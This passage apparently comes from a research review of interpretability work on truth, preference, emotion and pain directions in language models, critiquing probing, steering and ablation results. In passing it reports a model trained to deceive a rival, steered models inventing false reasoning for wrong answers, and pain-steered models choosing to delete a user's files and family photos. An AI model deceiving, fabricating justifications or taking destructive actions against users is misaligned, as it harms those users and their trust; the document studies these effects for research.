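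*The Truth Was Never Gone* provides a clearer case of a signal that researchers can read but not steer with, at least at small doses. A probe had recovered the true answer perfectly from a model that had learned to deceive a rival. The researchers added the probe's direction to the model during conversations with that rival. If the model used this signal to choose its lies, a push towards "yes" when the true answer was "no" would have made it say "no", accidentally telling the rival the truth. But in 1,000 trials at each dose, the model never told the rival the truth.

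With no successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.3%. The pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical activation length, so larger pushes might have worked. The model had never told the rival the truth without steering, so the experiment could detect an increase but not a decrease.

Steering can also affect answers that are already correct. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), a vector meant to repair faulty reasoning also affected correct reasoning, about 39% as strongly. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when steering makes some correct answers wrong.

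A model may need more than one direction to represent truth. Cho and colleagues swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers and found that at most five dimensions accounted for the effect on the model's prediction. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, identified sets of several directions that together control truth-related behaviour in more than one family of models. If so, steering along a single truth direction could work well without affecting most of what the model uses to judge truth, and removing that direction could also leave most of it intact.

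### Removing the preference direction

If Gemma relied on the preference direction to choose, removing it should disrupt its choices. Gilg and colleagues removed the direction at every token, at one or more layers, and asked Gemma to choose again. For each pair, they took the most common choice over three attempts and compared it with Gemma's choice when the direction was intact. As a control, they repeated this with five random directions.

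Removing the preference direction left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. This could mean that the direction is unnecessary. Strangely, removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged, even though a random direction should have less to do with preferences than one fitted to predict them.

Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the model spreads its choice over many directions. It can then choose without the preference direction, while a random direction may overlap with several that it does use. The claim that the choice is spread out is plausible. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports something similar for the language a model writes in. The main language direction reliably switches the output language, but removing it doesn't completely erase the language from the model's activations. Iterated projection also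 showed that Gemma's other directions still predict utilities on familiar topics, so the model has other information it could use to choose.

The second half is harder to accept. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random direction overlaps only slightly with any particular direction, so removing it removes only a little of each useful direction. It is unclear why that should do more harm than removing all of one direction that predicts choices well.

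Gilg and colleagues also mention that removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter in such a large space. This could explain the result for the preference direction, but it conflicts with the finding that removing random directions did change choices.

A more mundane explanation is that the two removals changed the activations by different amounts. Removing a direction moves an activation by the size of its readout, and some coordinates of a model's activations are far larger than the rest. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* describes such outlier dimensions as dominating the variance while carrying no useful information. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 1,000, has nothing to do with preference, and the other 5,375 have values of about 1. A random direction gives every coordinate a typical weight of $1/\sqrt{5376}\approx0.014$, so its readout is typically about

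$$\frac{1000}{\sqrt{5376}}\approx 14$$

A preference probe would learn to give the large coordinate almost no weight, and its readout might be about 1. Removing the random direction would then move the activation about 14 times as far as removing the probe's direction. The random removals would disrupt the model more even if it did use the preference direction. These numbers are invented, but researchers can easily test the explanation by recording how far each removal moves the activations and choosing random directions that move them equally far. They could also replace each readout with its average instead of zero, which would leave constant offsets unchanged.

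The steering and removal experiments measured different things, which may explain why steering with a random direction had no effect but removing one did. The steering experiment measured how often the model chose the steered task. If steering with a random direction changed many choices, half towards that task and half away from it, that rate would stay the same. The removal experiment counted every changed choice, whichever way it went.

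None of this explains why the model hardly depends on the preference direction. The model may have copies of the same information elsewhere, or later layers may restore what the researchers removed. The probe may also have found a direction that separates liked from disliked tasks but isn't the one the model uses. In the earlier example, removing a separating direction left most of the difference between the groups in place. The possibility least favourable to Gilg and colleagues is that a strong push along the direction sets off a response that plays little part in ordinary choices.

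Removing a larger subspace, as they suggest, would help to test for copies. To test whether the direction matters in ordinary choices, researchers could swap the two tasks' readouts along it and leave everything else the same. If the poem normally has a readout of 2 and the spreadsheet 1, the poem would get 1 and the spreadsheet 2. Both values occur naturally, so an unnaturally large push could not explain a change in the model's choice.

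### Copying the end-of-turn activation

Patching locates where the model represents its choice without assuming any particular direction in activation space. Gilg and colleagues took 100 tasks and presented all 4,950 possible pairs in both orders. They saved the activation at the end of the user's turn in one order and pasted it into the model's run on the other order. Suppose the model prefers a poem to a spreadsheet, and the saved run lists the poem second. If the activation encodes "choose the second task", pasting it into the run that lists the poem first should make the model choose the spreadsheet.

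Pasting the activation at every layer flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of cases. Pasting it at one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped the choice more than half the time between layers 28 and 34, and almost never flipped it from layer 35 onwards. A natural interpretation is that the model compares the tasks in the middle layers, stores the result at the end of the turn, and has read it by layer 35. Layers 28 to 34 come directly after the layers where steering the tasks' own tokens worked.

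Probes can still read preferences from the end-of-turn token well after layer 35, although changing the token's activation at those layers no longer affects the choice. The information remains after the model has finished using it, so a high probe score at a late layer is weak evidence that the layer affects the choice.

A further experiment examined what the copied activation contains. When both runs used the same two tasks, the choice flipped in about 84% of cases. Changing the labels from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" lowered the flip rate only to 75%, so the activation doesn't just contain the letter the model is about to write. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered the rate to 31%. Gilg and colleagues attribute this 31% to a positional signal ("choose whatever is in this place") and the other 53 percentage points to a task-identity signal, which works only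 if the preferred task is available.

The evidence for a positional component is convincing, since the new prompt contained neither of the original tasks. The evidence for a task-identity component is less clear. If the model prefers the poem in both orders, a "choose the poem" signal would keep it on the poem, and only a positional signal could make it switch to the spreadsheet. The size of the positional component is also uncertain. With unrelated tasks, the model may already favour the same position as the copied activation, in which case even a perfect positional signal would not flip its choice. If this happened half the time, a purely positional signal that worked in 84% of cases would flip only 42% of choices. Gilg and colleagues describe the patching evidence as tentative.

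Patching also copies all 5,376 numbers in the end-of-turn activation at once, so it shows that the activation carries the choice, but not that the preference direction is the part that carries it. Copying only the component along that direction between layers 28 and 34 would test this. If the choice still flipped, the model would be using the direction at values it produces itself.

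## Emotion and pain directions and their control sets

Gilg and colleagues looked for a direction that predicted a model's choices. Other researchers extract a direction from text about bliss, hostility or pain, and then test whether it is related to what the model chooses. What such a direction represents depends heavily on the text they contrast with the emotion or pain text.

### How Anthropic extracted 171 emotion vectors

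Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting from 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". The model wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all, without using the emotion word or its synonyms. The researchers averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

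$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction. It should also remove most effects of topic, because the stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics. The result contrasts each emotion with the average emotion rather than with the absence of emotion.

The researchers then ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the principal components that explained half the variance in its activations, and removed them from every emotion vector. This was meant to remove variation unrelated to emotion.

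In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied. The readout for "afraid" rose as the dose became dangerous, which would not happen if the direction detected only frightening words.

### Emotion vectors and choices

To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful to unsafe. They asked the model to choose between every two activities in both orders, 4,032 questions in all, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, the probability of choosing activity $i$ over activity $j$ is

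$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

where $R$ is the score. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

The researchers then asked how the model would feel about each activity and read the emotion vectors at the activity's tokens. The "blissful" readout correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" readout at −0.74. These correlations could arise because the vectors represent the content of the activities rather than the model's preferences. Defrauding the elderly is hostile whatever the model wants, so a direction that only detects hostile content would also predict that the model avoids it. Comparing activities within each category, or adding a text-encoder baseline like that of Gilg and colleagues, would help separate the two explanations.

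The steering test is better evidence. The researchers split the activities into two groups of 32 and added an emotion vector at the tokens of only one group. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead wins 77% of the time, and one with a 303-point deficit wins 15%. Across 35 emotions, the Elo shift from steering with an emotion correlated at 0.85 with that emotion's original correlation with Elo.

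The vectors can therefore change which activity the model picks as the one it prefers. But the added vectors were half as long as the average activation and were applied across the middle layers, whereas Gilg and colleagues needed only 6% at one layer. We may learn little from additions this large about what the vectors do at their normal values. The model also only had to pick a letter, not carry out the activity.

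### What 171 correlated vectors imply

When 171 vectors are tested, some are likely to correlate with Elo by chance. With 64 activities, an unrelated vector's correlation with Elo has a standard deviation of about 0.13. If all 171 vectors were independent and unrelated to Elo, about nine would have correlations beyond ±0.25, and the largest would typically be about 0.35 in magnitude. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a correlation here must reach about 0.43 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations for "blissful" and "hostile" are well above that.

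This assumes that the 64 activities are independent, which is doubtful because they come in eight categories. If the activities within a category were interchangeable, there would be only eight data points, and even −0.74 would fail the correction. The effective number of data points is somewhere between eight and 64.

The vectors aren't independent either. In *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.974. One way to estimate how many independent directions a set contains is

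$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of variance along principal component $i$. Claude's first two components have shares of 26% and 15%, so its 171 vectors count as at most 11. Gemma's count as about six. The Bonferroni correction is therefore too strict, but it would also be wrong to treat each emotion as a separate finding.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference tests on Llama 3.1 8B and found that 139 of the 171 vectors had correlations with Elo stronger than ±0.3. A single axis from unpleasant to pleasant could produce nearly all of these correlations. It would also be hard to show that bliss in particular matters, rather than joy or contentment.

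The correlation of 0.85 in the steering test has the same weakness. If the 35 vectors all lay along one line, some pointing one way and the rest the other, the graph would contain only two distinct points. The correlation would then be exactly 1 or −1, as long as steering in the two directions had different effects. A strong correlation may therefore reflect a single difference in pleasantness rather than separate effects of 35 emotions.

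This helps interpret Hong's most surprising result, a correlation of −0.962. Only 3 of the 35 emotions shifted preferences in the expected direction. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities by 4.6 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Hong takes the strong correlation as evidence of a robust causal structure and suggests that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities so firmly that the average fell. An earlier run without the unsafe and misaligned categories gave the expected sign.

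The shifts are so small that their sign probably means little. Hong attributes their small size to Llama's narrower range of Elo scores, but by Hong's figures the range was 3.6 times narrower, while the shifts were about 50 times smaller. The choice of layer is a more likely cause. Hong steered only at layer 21 of 32, about two thirds of the way through the model, and in Gemma-3-27B, steering along the preference direction had stopped working by that depth.

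The arrangement of the vectors replicates better than their effect on choices. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set of 205,200 stories with Claude and ran them through the pre-trained Gemma 2 27B. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. But the correlation was already 0.48 in the model's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. Neither Hollowell nor *Gemotions* tested preferences.

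### Nine control sets for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg looked for a single pain direction in 25 open-weight models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 200 sentences that end with "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. Moral pain means having to act against one's values, and cognitive pain includes repeated failure. The other half of the sentences come from five control categories.

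Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for pain. They then removed the principal components $u_1,\dots,u_k$ that explained half the variance among the controls:

$$v=\mu_{\text{pain}}-\mu_{\text{control}}, \qquad v_{\text{denoised}}=v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i^\top v)\,u_i$$

They later added four more control sets, which they used only for testing:

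| Control set | Contents | Rival reading it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Threats without harm | The direction tracks danger |
| Negative emotion | Mainly anger and disgust | It tracks any unpleasant feeling |
| Negative events | Things going badly, such as taxes | It tracks bad news |
| Bodily sensation | Sunlight on the skin, a weighted blanket | It tracks the body |
| Neutral | "The train enters the station" | It tracks the sentence format |
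| Arousal (added later) | Intense positive experiences | It tracks intensity |
| Everyday text (added later) | Facts and daily activities | The result depends on the first neutral sentences |
| Numbness (added later) | Injuries that don't hurt | It tracks injury |
| Sadness (added later) | Low mood without pain or injury | It tracks low mood |

On held-out sentences with natural wording, the direction separated pain from the first five controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. The added sets are a stricter test because they were not used to build the direction. Pain sentences averaged about 0.7 to 0.9 along the direction, while painless injuries averaged between −0.4 and 0.3. But in every model, painless injuries scored higher than all the controls without injuries, so the direction partly tracks injury.

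The pain direction was nearly perpendicular to those for fear and negative emotion, with average cosines of 0.12 and 0.21. These low cosines mostly reflect which text was subtracted from pain, so they are weak evidence that models represent pain separately from other bad states. Suppose neutral text has the activation (0,0), fear (1,0) and pain (1,1), where the first number is unpleasantness and the second is hurt. Subtracting neutral text from pain gives (1,1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the fear direction. Subtracting fear instead gives (0,1), which has a cosine of 0 with it.

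When Tagliabue and colleagues measured every direction against neutral text, the pain direction's cosine similarity rose to 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. Pain therefore shares a large component with other unpleasant states. The original pain direction excludes much of that component, and the controls show that what remains is consistent.

### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

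If the pain direction represents the model's own pain, it should respond more to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 420 short conversations, reading the activation just before the reply. On a scale where the average conversation scored zero, harm to the model, such as insults and repeated rejection, averaged 0.43, compared with −0.35 for neutral conversations and −0.60 for a user's suffering. Harm to the model scored above a user's suffering in all 25 models. The fear direction scored higher for a user's suffering (0.38) than for harm to the model (0.16).

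The two kinds of conversation differ in content as well as target, since the model receives insults while the user describes grief or illness. The researchers therefore rewrote 60 conversations to change the target, for example by replacing "You're an idiot" with "I'm an idiot". The pain readout fell by about 0.4 to 0.5, although most of the words stayed the same.

Further tests make it doubtful that the direction is specifically about the model. When the researchers swapped the roles and read the activation at the point where the user was about to reply, the gap between harm and suffering was 0.98, down from 1.07. The gap was at least as large when they told the model it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. The direction may track harm to whoever speaks next. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), an independent follow-up, found the self/other pattern in some early and middle layers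 but evidence against it in late ones.

### The relief button

Animals in pain may seek out a drug that relieves it, and Tagliabue and colleagues tested three Qwen 2.5 models for similar behavior. They first fine-tuned the models to stop automatically denying that they have feelings, then steered each one along the pain direction and offered it two buttons. One button was described as relieving the model's pain, often with a harmful side effect such as deleting the user's files, and the other usually did nothing.

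Pressing the relief button switched off the steering in one condition and changed nothing in the other. A model seeking relief should press again mainly when the first press has failed. When the button had harmful side effects, the two larger models pressed it again in 24% to 72% of trials if the first press had switched off the steering, and in 88% to 97% if it hadn't.

Random directions gave almost the same result. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two conditions was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with random ones. Steering with either kind of direction seems to make the model choose buttons it would normally avoid, and switching the steering off restores its usual behaviour. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model was seeking relief. When relief had no side effect, the model chose it less often under pain steering (56%) than without steering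 (86%).

The harmful choices also didn't depend on relief. The researchers removed the promise and offered the same model the deletion of the user's poems and family photos against various alternatives:

| Chose to delete the photos | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Instead of turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
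| Instead of deleting spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

Sadness is the most informative control. Using the lamp, Ferrara got 80% to 83% for pain and 16% to 29% for sadness, with and without the fine-tuning. Sadness and pain would have looked similar if the only alternative had been doing nothing.

This still doesn't show that pain steering makes the model prefer harm. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times for 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Steering may only make the harmful option more prominent, which could also explain the steering results of Gilg and colleagues. They could test this by steering toward one task and asking which task the model would rather avoid. The model should name the other task if the direction represents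 preference, but the same task if it only represents prominence.

A general direction for unpleasantness may be closer to preference than the pain direction. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built such a direction from first-person passages about positive and negative states. According to Tagliabue and colleagues, models avoid options paired with this direction. When OLMo-2 32B was given a reset tool with no description, it used the tool on 21% to 35% of turns under the unpleasantness direction, compared with 2% to 5% under the pain direction and 7% to 9% under random directions. The figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is rough.

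Neither the emotion study nor the pain study shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply subjective experience, and Tagliabue and colleagues point out that steering might make a model play a character in pain. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. In Ferrara's main tests, Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly. The model failed to report a state that researchers could detect, but this doesn't show whether it experienced that state.

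### Whether a control set can match everything else

A story about grief contains words like "funeral" and "empty" even if it never mentions grief. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much information such vocabulary carries on its own by representing each text as the average of fixed word vectors, which ignores context and word order. This baseline separated pain from the first five controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. It also reproduced how the overlap between pain and fear depends on the subtraction. On stories about 12 emotions, also written without naming them, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88.

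The language models still did better than the word vectors. They separated pain from intense positive experiences in every case, while the word vectors reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71. When Tagliabue and colleagues ran the self/other test on four sets of word vectors, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30, compared with 1.03 for the language models. The word-vector baseline doesn't apply to the steering results.

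Neither people nor models can match a control set on everything but the target when the words convey the target. Replacing every word that suggests pain would also remove the pain. Researchers can get closer when a small edit changes the meaning, such as changing the dose of Tylenol or switching "you" to "I", but even these edits change more than one thing. For example, changing "you're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" removes the user's attack on the model, but the user may now be suffering.

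How the dataset defines pain also limits which controls are possible. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered models along the pain direction, the models mostly wrote about being worthless or a failure and hardly mentioned their bodies. Of the 21 kinds of conversation, those about a user's physical pain had the lowest readout. The direction might therefore represent shame or self-reproach more than pain. None of the nine control sets tests this directly, because the dataset counts humiliation and repeated failure as kinds of pain. Extracting a direction from physical pain alone, with shame among the controls, would show how much of the effect remains.

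## Whether belief and preference share a direction

The pain direction looked almost perpendicular to other unpleasant states, or fairly close to them, depending on which text the researchers subtracted. Comparisons between truth and preference have the same problem. A truth direction $t$ and a preference direction $p$ could be separate, could be one direction that researchers have estimated twice, or could overlap. In the last case, each combines a common part $c$ with a part of its own:

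$$t=\alpha c+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,t', \qquad p=\beta c+\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,p'$$

If all the vectors have length one, and $c$, $t'$ and $p'$ are perpendicular to one another, the cosine similarity of $t$ and $p$ is $\alpha\beta$. It is 0 if $t$ and $p$ have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. With $\alpha=\beta=0.8$ it is 0.64. This value doesn't show what the common part represents, which might be truth, goodness, or something else, such as the model's readiness to answer "yes".

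### The valence-assent axis

Lu and colleagues argue that language models' judgments of what is good and what is true lie along one dominant direction. They call it the valence-assent axis, where valence is how positive or negative something is and assent is agreement with a claim.

This judgment axis, as the paper first calls it, is the principal component described earlier, which captured 26.3% of the variance at layer 28 of Qwen2.5-14B. The model had to respond to value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" with A for support or B for oppose, and the activations come from the last token before its answer. No other component's correlation with the model's decisions reached 0.3.

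Steering along this axis also made the model rate the tone of news headlines as more positive or more negative, even though the answer letters were now M and N. In another test, the model chose between two words with no question attached. Steering changed its choices when one word was favourable and the other unfavourable, such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

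Lu and colleagues then extracted two more axes. They took a valence axis from activations while the model classified single words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. They took a truth axis from 100 claims about the alphabet, such as "a" comes before "b", which the model had to call right or wrong. Readouts along the judgment axis correlated at 0.964 with those along the valence axis on the word data, and at 0.995 with those along the truth axis on the alphabet data.

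The axis also affected written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a wrong answer, it often invented support for that answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Asked about toads and frogs, it listed their differences when steered towards "no" and explained how biologists classify them when steered towards "yes". The researchers conclude that the model builds its reasoning to fit an answer the axis has already determined.

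In a more open task, the model evaluated contested claims, including conspiracy theories. Its reasoning was sound in 66.7% of cases when it was pushed most strongly towards opposing a claim, but in only 36.7% when pushed most strongly towards supporting one. This difference is unsurprising, because it is hard to give sound arguments for claims like aliens having visited Earth.

Steering along the axis changed value judgments, headline ratings and reasoning about facts in all eight models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The axis therefore has broad effects on verdicts, but the comparison between axes is better evidence about whether "good" and "true" share a direction.

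### What a correlation of 0.995 means

The judgment axis and the truth axis point in different directions, despite the correlation of 0.995. When Lu and colleagues compared the vectors themselves, the judgment axis had a similarity of only 0.640 with the truth axis and 0.556 with the valence axis. They measured similarity by correlating the entries of the two vectors, which gives almost the same result as the cosine if the entries average close to zero. A cosine of 0.640 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees.

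The readouts can agree so much better than the vectors because of how the researchers defined the truth axis. As the first principal component, it is the direction along which the alphabet activations vary most. Suppose this variance is $\lambda_1$, another direction $u$ has cosine $c$ with the axis, and the activations have variance $\bar\lambda$ along the rest of $u$. The two readouts then correlate at

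$$r=\frac{c\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sqrt{c^2\lambda_1+(1-c^2)\bar\lambda}}$$

In a model with 5,000 dimensions, if the first component has 26% of the variance and the other dimensions share the rest equally, $\bar\lambda$ is about $0.0006\lambda_1$. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 with the first component would then have a readout correlation of 0.97, and a random direction would typically have one of about 0.5, positive or negative. Real directions tend to lean towards dimensions with more variance, which lowers these figures, but the actual cosine was also far above 0.1. The readout correlation of 0.995 therefore adds little to the cosine of 0.640.

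The alphabet claims also fall into two groups, true and false, which is enough to make the readouts of unrelated directions correlate, as in the earlier example of truth and preference. But a correlation of 0.995 from this alone would require the groups to be about 28 standard deviations apart, so the readouts probably also agree to some extent within each group. This agreement could reflect the model's confidence in its answer. Reporting the correlation separately for true and false claims would show how strong this agreement is.

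The similarity of 0.640 is better evidence of a common part than the readout correlation is. It is far above the chance level for random directions and close to a realistic maximum. When the researchers extracted the judgment axis twice from the same kind of statements, once from A-or-B answers and once from ratings between 0 and 9, the two versions had a similarity of 0.761. The similarity between the truth and judgment axes is 84% of that, even though the truth axis comes from a different task.

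Lu and colleagues compared the valence and truth axes with the judgment axis but not with each other, which is the comparison that matters most here. The published cosines with the judgment axis are 0.556 and 0.640, so the cosine between the valence and truth axes could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.99. If the two overlap only along the judgment axis, it is $0.556\times0.640\approx0.36$.

### Goodness, truth or agreement

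The judgment axis can't represent one particular output word, because the favourable answer was "A" in one task, "M" in another and "right" in a third. But in each task, one answer means accepting what the prompt puts forward and the other means rejecting it, so the axis could simply represent acceptance. Lu and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the axis as a "control signal for assent". They expect it to have little influence on a question like "3+8=?", where there is nothing to accept or reject.

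Their results on the alphabet task fit this reading. In seven of the eight models, the axis scores predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 1.000 for its own answers and 0.706 for the correct ones. This is evidence that the axis does not track the facts, but it could still track belief, since a model that is wrong about the alphabet would presumably believe its wrong answers.

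Mistral-7B gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its scores still ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.887. It apparently leaned so far towards one answer that it gave that answer to most questions, but how far it leaned still differed between true and false claims. Villuri and colleagues found the same pattern in the margin between "YES" and "NO". A stronger lean towards "right" could reflect a firmer belief or just a greater tendency to agree.

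The test with word pairs is some evidence that the direction doesn't represent only agreement, because a choice between two words involves no claim to agree with. But "correct" and "positive" are words of agreement, so a direction for "yes" would favour them too. Lu and colleagues report a single effect for all the valenced pairs. A separate result for pairs such as "gain" and "loss" would be more informative.

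Researchers could separate the three readings by varying a claim's truth, its appeal and the wording of the question independently. The table shows the readout that each reading predicts:

| Claim and question | Truth | Goodness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines prevent measles." Is this correct? | High | High | High |
| "Vaccines prevent measles." Is this incorrect? | High | High | Low |
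| "Smoking causes cancer." Is this correct? | High | Low | High |
| "Smoking causes cancer." Is this incorrect? | High | Low | Low |
| "Smoking is harmless." Is this correct? | Low | High | Low |
| "Smoking is harmless." Is this incorrect? | Low | High | High |

In the alphabet task, "right" was always the correct answer to a true claim, so truth and agreement always coincided. The test should use middle or late layers, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that readouts from early layers still reverse when a sentence contains "not".

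Two studies of moral judgment use designs of this kind. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) varied the style of moral reasoning (by rules or by consequences) independently of whether the verdict was favourable. In three models, the readout of each resulting direction correlated above 0.85 with its own factor and below 0.06 with the other. The researchers also used pairs in which the two styles conflict, to rule out a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt proposes.

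Making two properties completely independent can be hard. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examined whether models mix up moral value with other kinds of value, such as economic value. Good actions are usually pleasant too, so the researchers added pleasant clauses to immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses to moral ones. They aimed only to weaken the link between morality and pleasantness enough to measure each. Truth and appeal should be easier to separate, since many facts are unwelcome.

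### One verdict for many standards

A direction can look specific to one kind of judgment because researchers tested only that kind. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) avoided this by using 227 pairs of short phrases that covered several kinds. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, manners, beauty or the quality of evidence. A third group compared better and worse things or situations without judging anyone's conduct.

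Liga and colleagues changed all three kinds of judgment in all 14 models by adding one direction at the last token. They also selected ten attention heads in each model for their effect on moral answers. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90. If they had tested only moral pairs, they could easily have mistaken these heads for a circuit specific to morality.

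The models did represent which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard chosen by human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing or swapping the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all. A model can therefore represent verdicts in a largely shared way while separately representing the standard that applies.

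Truth and preference could be organised the same way, but these pairs can't show whether they are, because every pair has a better and a worse version, including the pairs about evidence. Testing this would require claims such as "Paris is in France", where neither truth nor falsehood is better for anyone.

### True and false statements on the preference direction

Gilg and colleagues tested whether their preference direction separates true statements from false ones. They fitted it to activations for single tasks, with no yes-or-no question in the prompt, so it is less likely than the valence-assent axis to detect that the model is about to write "yes", though it could still detect that the model is about to go along with a request.

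The statements are commonsense claims from the CREAK dataset that both models reliably judged correctly. The researchers either asked the model to say a statement or presented it as the model's own answer to a question. The average readouts for 500 true and 500 false statements were 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 on Qwen-3.5-122B. If the readouts are normally distributed with equal spread, a random true statement has a higher readout than a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

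A preference direction can separate true statements from false ones even if truth and preference don't share a direction. Developers train the Assistant to be honest, so it probably prefers saying true things to saying false ones. A preference direction should then separate them for the same reason that it separates harmless requests from harmful ones. The model would need to represent truth somewhere to have this preference, but it could represent truth along an entirely different direction.

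A further reason for doubt is that the text encoder's probe separated true from false statements about as well as the preference probe did. The separation may therefore come from the content of the statements. False commonsense claims often combine things that rarely go together, and a good encoder could represent this oddness.

Gilg and colleagues then told the model that it was a compulsive liar and that accuracy disgusted it. On Gemma, with statements in the user's turn, the gap fell from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements had the higher readout. The persona Aura, which is not a liar, reduced the gap but did not reverse it. The lying prompts had smaller effects on Qwen.

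The reversal suggests that the direction represents valuation or endorsement more than belief. A prompt about lying changes whether saying something true suits the character, but not which statements are true. A competent liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid saying it, so a readout of the liar's beliefs should keep its sign.

However, the encoder's readout also reversed when the prompt called for lies, so the same reversal can occur without any valuation. Truth probes can reverse too, as Lampinen and colleagues found on "opposite day" before the researchers added reversed examples to the training data.

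Truth probes can partly track endorsement even when persona prompts barely change their outputs. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted a model to play historical personas, the truth readout held up better in all 15 cases for a persona's own outdated beliefs than for other false claims. This would be expected if the directions for truth and endorsement overlapped.

A more direct comparison would test a truth probe and a preference probe on the same model, liar prompt and statements. If the truth probe, trained on reversed examples, kept its sign while the preference probe changed sign, the two could not be the same direction. Researchers could then subtract the shared part from each and test whether the rest of the truth direction still separates true from false statements when the model prefers the false ones.

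### Validity against plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues compared two concepts that people often confuse, validity and plausibility, and added two unrelated concepts as a baseline. This control would also help when comparing truth and preference. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the conclusion is absurd. For example, "some dogs are cats" follows from "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs". They called a conclusion plausible if it was true in the real world.

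The validity direction is the difference in mean activations between the model's "valid" and "invalid" answers, and the truth direction is the difference between its "true" and "false" answers about single statements. At layers where steering reliably changed the answers, the two directions had cosines of 0.48 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The validity direction had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13 with the direction for an unrelated task that used the same vocabulary and asked whether one word names a broader category than another. For a second unrelated task, which asked whether a request is harmful, the cosines were −0.12 to −0.17.

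If most of the overlap came from answering any two-option question, the control tasks should have shown it too. The small negative cosine for harmlessness may reflect a little of this effect. The prompt told the model to say "harmful" if a request could be harmful and "harmless" otherwise, so "harmful" confirmed the condition. In the other prompts, the confirming answers were "valid" and "true". A weak signal for confirmation would therefore make the harmlessness direction point slightly away from the validity direction.

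The same figure is evidence against a single broad axis for everything favourable. If that axis existed, the direction for "harmless", the more favourable answer, should have had a clearly positive cosine with validity. But this is only one concept, and deciding that a request is harmless may not involve liking it. Lu and colleagues' studies also lack a comparable control. A direction for an unrelated question, such as whether a word has more than five letters, would show how much of the 0.640 comes from the format.

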